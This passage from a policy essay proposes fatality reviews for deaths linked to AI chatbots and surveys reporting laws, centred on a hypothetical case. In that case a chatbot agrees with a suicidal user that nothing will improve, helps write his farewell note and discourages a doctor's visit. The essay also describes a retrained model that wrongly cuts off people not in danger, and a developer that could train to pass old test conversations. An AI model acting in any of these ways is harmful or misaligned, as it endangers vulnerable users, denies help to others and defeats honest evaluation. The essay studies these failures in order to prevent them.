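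Other research covers little beyond the recommendations themselves. *Recommendations from child fatality review teams* collected more than 300 recommendations from American reviews of deaths from abuse and neglect, and noted that nobody had examined what the teams produced in almost 30 years. Researchers who combined 11 studies of domestic homicide reviews found many recommendations about training, coordination between services and help for children, but little evidence of whether anyone had carried them out. By contrast, a survey shows what happened to recommendations from Victoria's coroners.

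The effect of these committees is hard to measure, partly because most of the kinds of death they review are so rare that a county would need decades of data to detect a change. Committees also tend to cover a whole country or state from the start, which leaves no area without one for comparison. A state planning to introduce overdose reviews could start them in randomly chosen counties and add the rest a year or two later. Overdoses are common enough in the United States that such a trial might detect a worthwhile effect.

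These committees may save lives, even though evidence that they do is missing. The blood-clot guidelines are a plausible success, and a committee that identified a specific fault in a product would have an easier task than one trying to improve thousands of hospitals. But on present evidence, a government could not promise that a committee on chatbot deaths would save lives.

### The dismissal of Georgia's committee

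Georgia's committee on maternal deaths had been reviewing medical records and, since 2017, interviewing relatives. State law kept patients' details secret. The committee judged 76 of the 78 deaths from the six leading causes in 2018 to 2020 preventable, according to an early summary of its findings reported by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. American committees generally call a death preventable if reasonable changes would have given the woman at least some chance of surviving, even if she would probably still have died.

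In September 2024 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that the committee had judged the deaths of Amber Thurman and Candi Miller preventable. Both had died in 2022, after Georgia banned most abortions from about the sixth week of pregnancy, and ProPublica linked their deaths to the ban. Two months later the state's public health commissioner dismissed every member of the committee, after an investigation failed to identify who had shared confidential information with outsiders.

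The state had a legitimate interest in stopping leaks. A nurse may not admit a mistake, and a widower may not describe his wife's last days, if they expect to read about it in the news. Hospitals may hand over fuller records when they trust the people reading them. If committee members could disclose whatever they thought the public should know, that trust would depend on each member's judgement.

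But the public also had a strong interest in the committee's conclusions. Voters and legislators were arguing over whether the ban endangered women, and a state body had evidence about it. Normally, its findings would have appeared years after the deaths, in a report that combined them with many others and might not have made the law's role clear. Dismissing the whole committee also punished members who had kept the rules, and it removed people who knew the cases well. It could easily discourage future members from reaching conclusions that embarrass the state, even in private.

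The two interests conflict less if a committee separates its findings about a person from its findings about a law or product. Georgia could have promptly published a finding that delays in care had contributed to deaths since the ban, without names, dates or hospitals. There were so few such deaths that people who knew the women might still have recognised them, but the public would not have had to rely on a leak. Keeping a committee's reports out of lawsuits, as federal law does with NTSB reports, could also encourage candour.

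Outsiders can also supervise a confidential committee without publishing its files. Kentucky's legislature has its own staff evaluate the child death panel's operations, procedures and recommendations every year. Such an evaluation could reveal that a panel was avoiding awkward subjects or that nobody was acting on its advice, though the public would not learn from it what happened to a particular child.

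A committee on deaths involving chatbots would face the same pressures, with a company's reputation at stake as well as a government's. Anonymity should protect the person who died and the people mentioned in the chat log. If it also hid the chatbot's name, parents could not protect their children from that chatbot, and other investigators could not test it.

### Whether committees record chatbot use

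The Department of Health and Social Care's *Child death reporting form* (2026), used in England's child death reviews, now asks whether the family used "ChatGPT/other AI tools", social media or parenting forums for advice about the child's final illness. The answer could reveal that a parent relied on a chatbot's mistaken reassurance about a fever. But the form does not ask whether the child had been talking to a chatbot, so it would miss most of the deaths that families have blamed on chatbots.

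The separate form for suicide and self-harm, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Supplementary reporting form* (2026), has no question about chatbots either. It has tick boxes for six social media platforms and three mental health apps, and asks whether the child had told anyone about suicidal thoughts. Someone who knew about a chatbot could mention it under "Involvement with the internet" or in another free-text box, but researchers cannot reliably count cases involving chatbots if people have to mention them unprompted.

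The main form does give a worried professional one faster option, because it has a question about any danger that needs urgent national attention, including the name and brand of a product. The examples now include online challenges and other social media issues, which were not in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Child death reporting form* (2024). A chatbot would fit there, and a single report could reach the national team long before there were enough deaths to show a pattern.

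Even then, the panel might know little about what the chatbot wrote. According to the form, panels are not normally expected to read original case files, so they would depend on another professional's summary of the chat log, if anyone had obtained it. Some professionals may not look for one. In August, NCMD published a paper on how paediatricians should assess young people's internet use, partly because many clinicians felt the subject was outside their remit.

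As of early December 2026, no committee in the UK or the United States appears to have published findings on chatbots and deaths. None of the recent titles on NCMD's *Publications* page mentions chatbots. *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (2025) looked at online activity more broadly, using written summaries of American death investigations to identify the kinds that contributed to young people's suicides. The same approach could identify chatbot use if the original investigator had recorded it.

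Adding a question about chatbots would take little work, but it belongs on the main form, which panels use for every child. If only the suicide form asked it, researchers would learn how many children who died by suicide had confided in a chatbot, but not how many other children had. A figure of 30 percent would be alarming if the figure among other children was 10 percent, but unremarkable if it was also 30 percent. Investigators would also need to check for chatbot use equally thoroughly in both groups, because police are much more likely to search a child's phone after a suicide than after a death from asthma.

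## Reporting laws and the design of a fatality review for AI developers

A review panel usually relies on a relative, a clinician or the police to notice that the person who died had been using a chatbot. The developer may know sooner. Several new laws require developers to report serious incidents to a public authority, but most of these laws would not cover the death of a single user.

In a hypothetical case, a 27-year-old man called Daniel dies by suicide after talking to an advanced general-purpose chatbot most nights for three months. The chatbot gave him a crisis number 40 times, but it also came to agree with him that nothing would improve, and it helped him write a farewell note. His family has told the developer about his death.

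### Would the developer have to report Daniel's death?

In California it almost certainly would not. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53 and in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to the model's internal parameters, alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results
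- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- a loss of control of the model causes death or injury
- outside a test designed to provoke it, the model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed or injured 35 people, so the shooting would have fallen below the threshold even if ChatGPT had done one of those things.

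A single death can be reportable if it results from a loss of control, a term the law does not define. The term more naturally describes a model that escapes attempts to direct it, but Daniel's family could argue that it also covers a chatbot that broke its developer's rules for weeks. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty for failing to report.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the final version of the RAISE Act, which the governor signed that March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in July. Both states give developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California, but the shorter deadline doesn't apply to deaths outside the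 definition.

A second California law is much more relevant. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. A general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users may well qualify. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for handling suicidal thoughts. The report can include only this information, so it would omit Daniel's death but count the 40 times the chatbot gave him a crisis number as referrals.

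An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required operators to undergo independent audits and to count how often a chatbot, rather than the user, brought up suicide. Legislators removed both requirements, but the final law allows people injured by a violation to sue.

The European Union's rules are broader because they require a report after a single death. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 73* applies when an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to someone's death, but only if the system is high-risk. High-risk systems are mainly those built into regulated products or used in areas such as policing, employment and education. The list of high-risk uses does not include general-purpose chatbots. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 also delayed the reporting duty, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus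 on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the new dates in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

The EU rule most likely to cover Daniel's death is a separate duty on companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to meet it. Under the code, a developer that has established or reasonably suspects that its model helped to cause a death must report the death within ten days of knowing that the model was involved, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must still meet the duty. It has applied since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026, according to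 the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the online guide EU Artificial Intelligence Act.

| Law or code | Deadline for a report | Who receives it | When the reporting duty starts | Would it cover Daniel's death? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | Almost certainly not |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 | Almost certainly not |
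| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | January 2027 | Almost certainly not |
| California SB 243 | Once a year | Office of Suicide Prevention | July 2027 | No, only the crisis referrals |
| EU Article 73 | 10 days after a death | National market surveillance authority | December 2027 or August 2028 | No, unless the system is high-risk |
| EU code of practice | 10 days after a death | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 | Probably, if the developer suspects a link |

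The developer's suspicion matters a great deal in the last row. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) suggests how officials might interpret an indirect cause, although it covers only high-risk systems. The test is whether the harm "in its concrete form" would probably not have occurred without the incident. Under that wording, a chatbot that brought a death forward by several months might count. The draft excludes harm caused by a user's wrong or unexpected use, which a developer could use to avoid reporting. But OpenAI publishes estimates of how many users discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week, so it could hardly call such conversations unexpected.

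Under the code, a developer that does report an incident must describe the chain of events, the model involved, the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, and any related near misses. Developers must also monitor the news and incident databases and let users and others report problems to them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must update the authorities every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. But the code's rules on publication cover safety frameworks and assessments of models, not incident reports, so Daniel's family might never learn that the developer had reported his death.

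### Proposals for investigating AI incidents

Through reporting, an authority learns only that something happened. Several proposals go further, and each has an equivalent in aviation. In 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB, to investigate serious failures and oversee important systems. The body that the Molly Rose Foundation has proposed to follow up coroners' warnings would do some of the same work in Britain.

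One objection to a single board for AI is that it would have to understand everything from medical software to loan decisions. It might also depend on the companies for expertise, since few people outside them know how their models work. A body that investigated only deaths would avoid the first problem. The second is harder to avoid, but the NTSB also depends on companies' expertise and still reaches its own conclusions.

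An incident database is cheaper and needs no legal powers. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, helped set up the public AI Incident Database in 2020 so that developers could learn from earlier failures, as aircraft designers do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor. The EU is trying to align its reporting rules with the OECD's, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*. Databases that rely on news reports can reveal a new kind of harm, but they rarely contain a full chat log, and the number of entries depends heavily on what journalists and lawyers choose to publicise.

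Under protected reporting, people can disclose problems with less fear of punishment. NASA has run such a system for American aviation since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but accidents and crimes are excluded. Protection could help a company hide wrongdoing, so these exclusions would be important for AI too.

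An expert group convened by California's governor recommended incident reporting in June 2025, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The resulting reporting law, SB 53, also protects some whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they disclose a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. An employee who noticed that a chatbot was discouraging suicidal users from seeing a doctor would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

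### A complete review of Daniel's death

No organisation appears to have proposed a full procedure for reviewing deaths like Daniel's. The one below combines existing laws, proposals and practices. Suppose that Daniel lived in England, that the developer is American, and that Parliament has created a review body with the power to demand records.

| Days after death | Step | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
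| 6 | Daniel's sister finds the chats and notifies the review body | SB 53 and the EU code, which both let members of the public report incidents |
| 7 | The body orders the developer to preserve its records and the model | British preservation notices; Article 73's limits on altering a system |
| 21 | The body obtains the records | Ofcom's information powers; the NTSB's subpoenas |
| 30 | A mixed panel starts work | Child death panels; MBRRACE-UK's assessors |
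| 45 | Engineers finish replaying parts of the log | The root cause analysis in the EU code; the NTSB's test of Ford's driver monitoring |
| 50 | The body sends an interim warning | Coroners' early PFD reports; MBRRACE-UK's alerts to hospitals |
| 120 | It publishes a graded finding and a recommendation | Drug-safety scales; MBRRACE-UK's grades of care |
| 176 | The developer's public reply is due | The 56-day limit for replying to a PFD report |
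| 240 | An outside laboratory tests the change | The independent audits in SB 315; Common Sense Media's tests |
| Every new main model for three years | The laboratory repeats the test | The NTSB's tracking of its recommendations |

Daniel's sister only has to give the review body credible evidence that he had discussed suicide with the chatbot in the last few months. If she also had to show that the chatbot contributed to his death, the body would have to decide whether to investigate before it had the records that could show whether it did. Coroners, doctors and police could also notify the body, and the developer would have to do so within ten days of learning of a death.

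The preservation order covers deleted chats, safety flags and staff notes, which might otherwise disappear within weeks. It also covers the version of the model that Daniel used. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The developer also has to keep the software and instructions needed to run it, which is more work. But once it has saved a working copy, it can fix the live product without destroying evidence. Article 73 similarly requires companies to tell the authorities before an investigation alters a system in a way that could hide the cause. The European Commission draft lists software updates and changes to log files as possible examples.

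Privacy is most at risk when people read the log. A small team that knows Daniel's identity first removes the names of his friends and relatives, along with his complaints to the chatbot about his father that have no bearing on Daniel's death. The panel then receives the last 90 days of conversations and can ask for earlier ones if it explains why it needs them. Daniel's parents can choose to read a summary instead of the log.

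The panel has seven members: two psychiatrists, a family doctor, a suicide-prevention researcher, two engineers without financial ties to the developer, and someone who has survived a suicidal crisis. The developer's staff explain the records but do not vote or help write the finding.

Interviews and medical records provide information that is missing from the log. Daniel had been depressed since his teens and had recently lost his job. Two weeks before he died, he cancelled a doctor's appointment. According to the log, the chatbot had told him the previous evening that the appointment would probably be a waste of time. This suggests the chatbot influenced his decision, but he had also cancelled two appointments before he started using it.

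The engineers replay the conversation up to that evening. The old model discourages him from going in 38 of 100 attempts, and the current model does so in 12. With only 100 attempts, the current model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 20 percent. Even 7 percent is far too high for a product used by millions, so the body warns the developer on day 50, before the panel has decided anything about Daniel. It also sends other developers a description of the fault so they can test their own models.

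The panel then grades the fault in the product separately from the chatbot's contribution to the death. It grades the fault "confirmed" because the engineers reproduced it. For the chatbot's contribution, members choose between "unassessable", "unlikely", "possible" and "probable". "Probable" has the same meaning as in a coroner's court. Five members choose "possible" and two choose "probable". The published finding gives this split and names the chatbot and the model version, but not Daniel.

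The body recommends that the developer make the model much less likely to discourage people from seeking medical care. It leaves the method to the developer, which knows the system better. The developer can reject the recommendation if it publishes its reasons. If it accepts, its reply must describe the change, give a completion date and state what result would count as success. Without these requirements, the developer could list safeguards it already had, as several companies did after the Molly Russell inquest.

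### Testing whether a fix makes the chatbot less useful

Daniel's developer retrains the model and announces that it has solved the problem. An outside laboratory then tests the model on 400 conversations the company has not seen. Half resemble Daniel's, and the rest are with people who are grieving, lonely or recovering from depression and want to talk, but are not in immediate danger.

| Result | Before the change | First attempt | Second attempt |
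|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraged someone at risk from getting help | 22 of 200 | 4 of 200 | 5 of 200 |
| Cut off someone who was not in immediate danger | 8 of 200 | 36 of 200 | 9 of 200 |

The first attempt nearly eliminates the original fault, but the model now refuses to continue many conversations that could have helped someone. It would have passed a test that covered only cases like Daniel's. The body keeps the recommendation open until the second attempt, which reduces the original fault almost as much without driving many other users away.

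The two rows should not simply be added, because failing a person in danger can be much worse than ending a harmless conversation. But far more users are merely sad than suicidal, so a small increase in unnecessary refusals could affect very many people. Before it sees the results, the panel should decide how large an increase it would accept. People who have used chatbots during a crisis should help make that decision, since many of them dislike the safeguards that experts favour.

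The laboratory also has to write fresh conversations for each new model, because a developer could train a model to respond well to the old ones without fixing the underlying problem. Developers could publish the result in the transparency report that SB 53 already requires when they release a new frontier model.

Independent audits under SB 315 are a useful precedent but would not replace a fatality review. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that auditors will check whether a developer complies with the Act's requirements for a safety framework. Those requirements concern catastrophic risks, so a company could pass the audit even if its chatbot handles suicidal users badly.

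### Which deaths to review in full

A review body could not examine every death as thoroughly as Daniel's. Suppose a country has 6,000 suicides a year, roughly the number in England and Wales, and relatives or officials report that 5 percent of those people had discussed suicide with a chatbot. If a full review costs £30,000, reviewing all 300 cases would cost £9 million a year.

The body could instead screen every case for about £500. A trained reader would look at the safety flags and the final weeks of the log. Some cases would then go straight to a full review: the deaths of children, cases in which the user also killed someone else, and those in which the chatbot had encouraged suicide or discouraged the person from getting help. Suppose there are 30 of these. The body would choose one in ten of the other 270 at random, which adds 27. The total cost would be:

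(300 × £500) + (57 × £30,000) = £1.86 million

The random sample is important because screening will miss some faults. If the full reviews find a serious fault in three of the 27 sampled cases, the best estimate is that 30 of the 270 had one. The true number could plausibly be between about 10 and 75, so the body should combine several years of results before drawing firm conclusions. It should also report the sampled cases separately from the 30 it selected for their seriousness, because mixing them would make chatbots look more dangerous than they are.

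Neither group includes people whose families never discovered that they used a chatbot. To estimate the number of these cases, the review body could take a random sample of other suicides and ask the families for permission to search the phones of those who died. A few dozen searches a year would show whether the reported 5 percent was roughly right or far too low.

The body should also spend some of its time on near misses, which the European Commission code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Someone who survives a suicide attempt can explain how they understood the chatbot's replies and whether a different answer would have mattered, which can't be learned from logs. Far more people survive suicide attempts than die from them. The body should approach survivors only through their doctors, and only when they are well enough to feel comfortable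 refusing.

### Developers in other countries

A British review body could order an American developer to hand over Daniel's chats, and the developer could reply, as Google did to Leo Barber's coroner, that American law forbids it. The reviewers could partly avoid this problem by getting the transcript from Daniel's laptop and asking the developer only for less restricted records, such as the model version and the times of the safety flags. This would not work if Daniel had deleted the chats or his family could not unlock the laptop.

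A more reliable solution is to settle the terms before anyone dies. From January 2027, large developers must file a statement naming their owners and contacts before operating a frontier model in Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster. A country could similarly require each large chatbot developer to name a local representative who must answer preservation notices within a day. The penalties would need to be larger than in Illinois, which can fine a developer $1,000 a day for operating without a statement, a trivial amount for a company with annual revenue above $500 million.

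Blocking a chatbot because its developer refuses to cooperate would be harder to justify, since millions of users would lose access, some of them possibly during a crisis. Smaller countries would have little influence over a foreign company on their own, but they could share a review body or accept another country's findings about the same model. A fault that a British laboratory reproduces will usually be present in the same version in other countries, though models can behave differently in other languages.

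### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' internal parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. If Daniel had run such a model on his own computer, the developer would have no account, log or safety flags for him. It would probably never hear about his death, and so could not report it. When people use open-weight models through an app, as many do, the app's operator or its hosting company may hold the records.

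The investigation would be easier in one respect, because the panel could download the same model and replay Daniel's conversations without the developer's permission, even years later. But users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, so the panel would have to find out whether someone had modified this one. Testing the original and modified versions would show which had the fault.

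| What the panel finds | Who should receive the recommendation |
|---|---|
| The original model has the fault | The developer, with copies to the main hosting companies and apps |
| Only a modified version has the fault | Whoever modified it, and any site that distributes it |
| An app's own instructions produced the harmful replies | The app's operator |

A developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, but it can release a corrected version, publish a warning and ask hosting companies to switch. Most people who use an app do not choose its model, so persuading a few large operators to switch could protect many of them. It would not protect someone who runs an old copy at home. The inability to recall a model is a drawback of publishing its weights, and should be weighed against benefits such as private use and the freedom of outside researchers to test the model.

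Another reason American reporting laws would miss many of these cases is that they apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a companion app can be convincing with a much smaller model. A duty to report deaths should therefore depend on what a service does and how many people use it, not on how much computing power was used to train its model.

### Who pays, and what lawyers may use

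Developers could fund the reviews through a levy based on their number of users. Illinois will charge large frontier developers a share of its agency's administrative costs. The levy should not depend on how many deaths a company reports, because a company would then pay less if it failed to notice deaths. Similarly, SB 315 does not allow an auditor's payment to depend on the result of the audit.

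Legal exposure is a greater obstacle than the money. A developer that reports Daniel's death gives his family's lawyers evidence that it suspected a link. The EU tells companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from public-records requests. These exemptions should make companies more willing to report, but they also make it harder for outsiders to see whether the authorities act on the reports.

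The NTSB's compromise seems better. Under it, Daniel's family could use the chat log, the safety flags and the replay results in a lawsuit, but not the review body's final finding. Any document that existed before the review would stay available to the family's lawyers, so a company could not shield an embarrassing email by giving it to the review body. Regulators and prosecutors could still act if the company had destroyed records or lied.

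Under this arrangement, families would lose the use in court of an independent panel's conclusion that a chatbot probably contributed to a death, which would be powerful evidence. In exchange, they would get the records within weeks of the death, without having to sue. That would help families like Sophie Rottenberg's, who want to know what happened but do not want a lawsuit. For families that do sue, the records would probably be more useful than the panel's conclusion, because their own experts could examine them and reach a firmer one.
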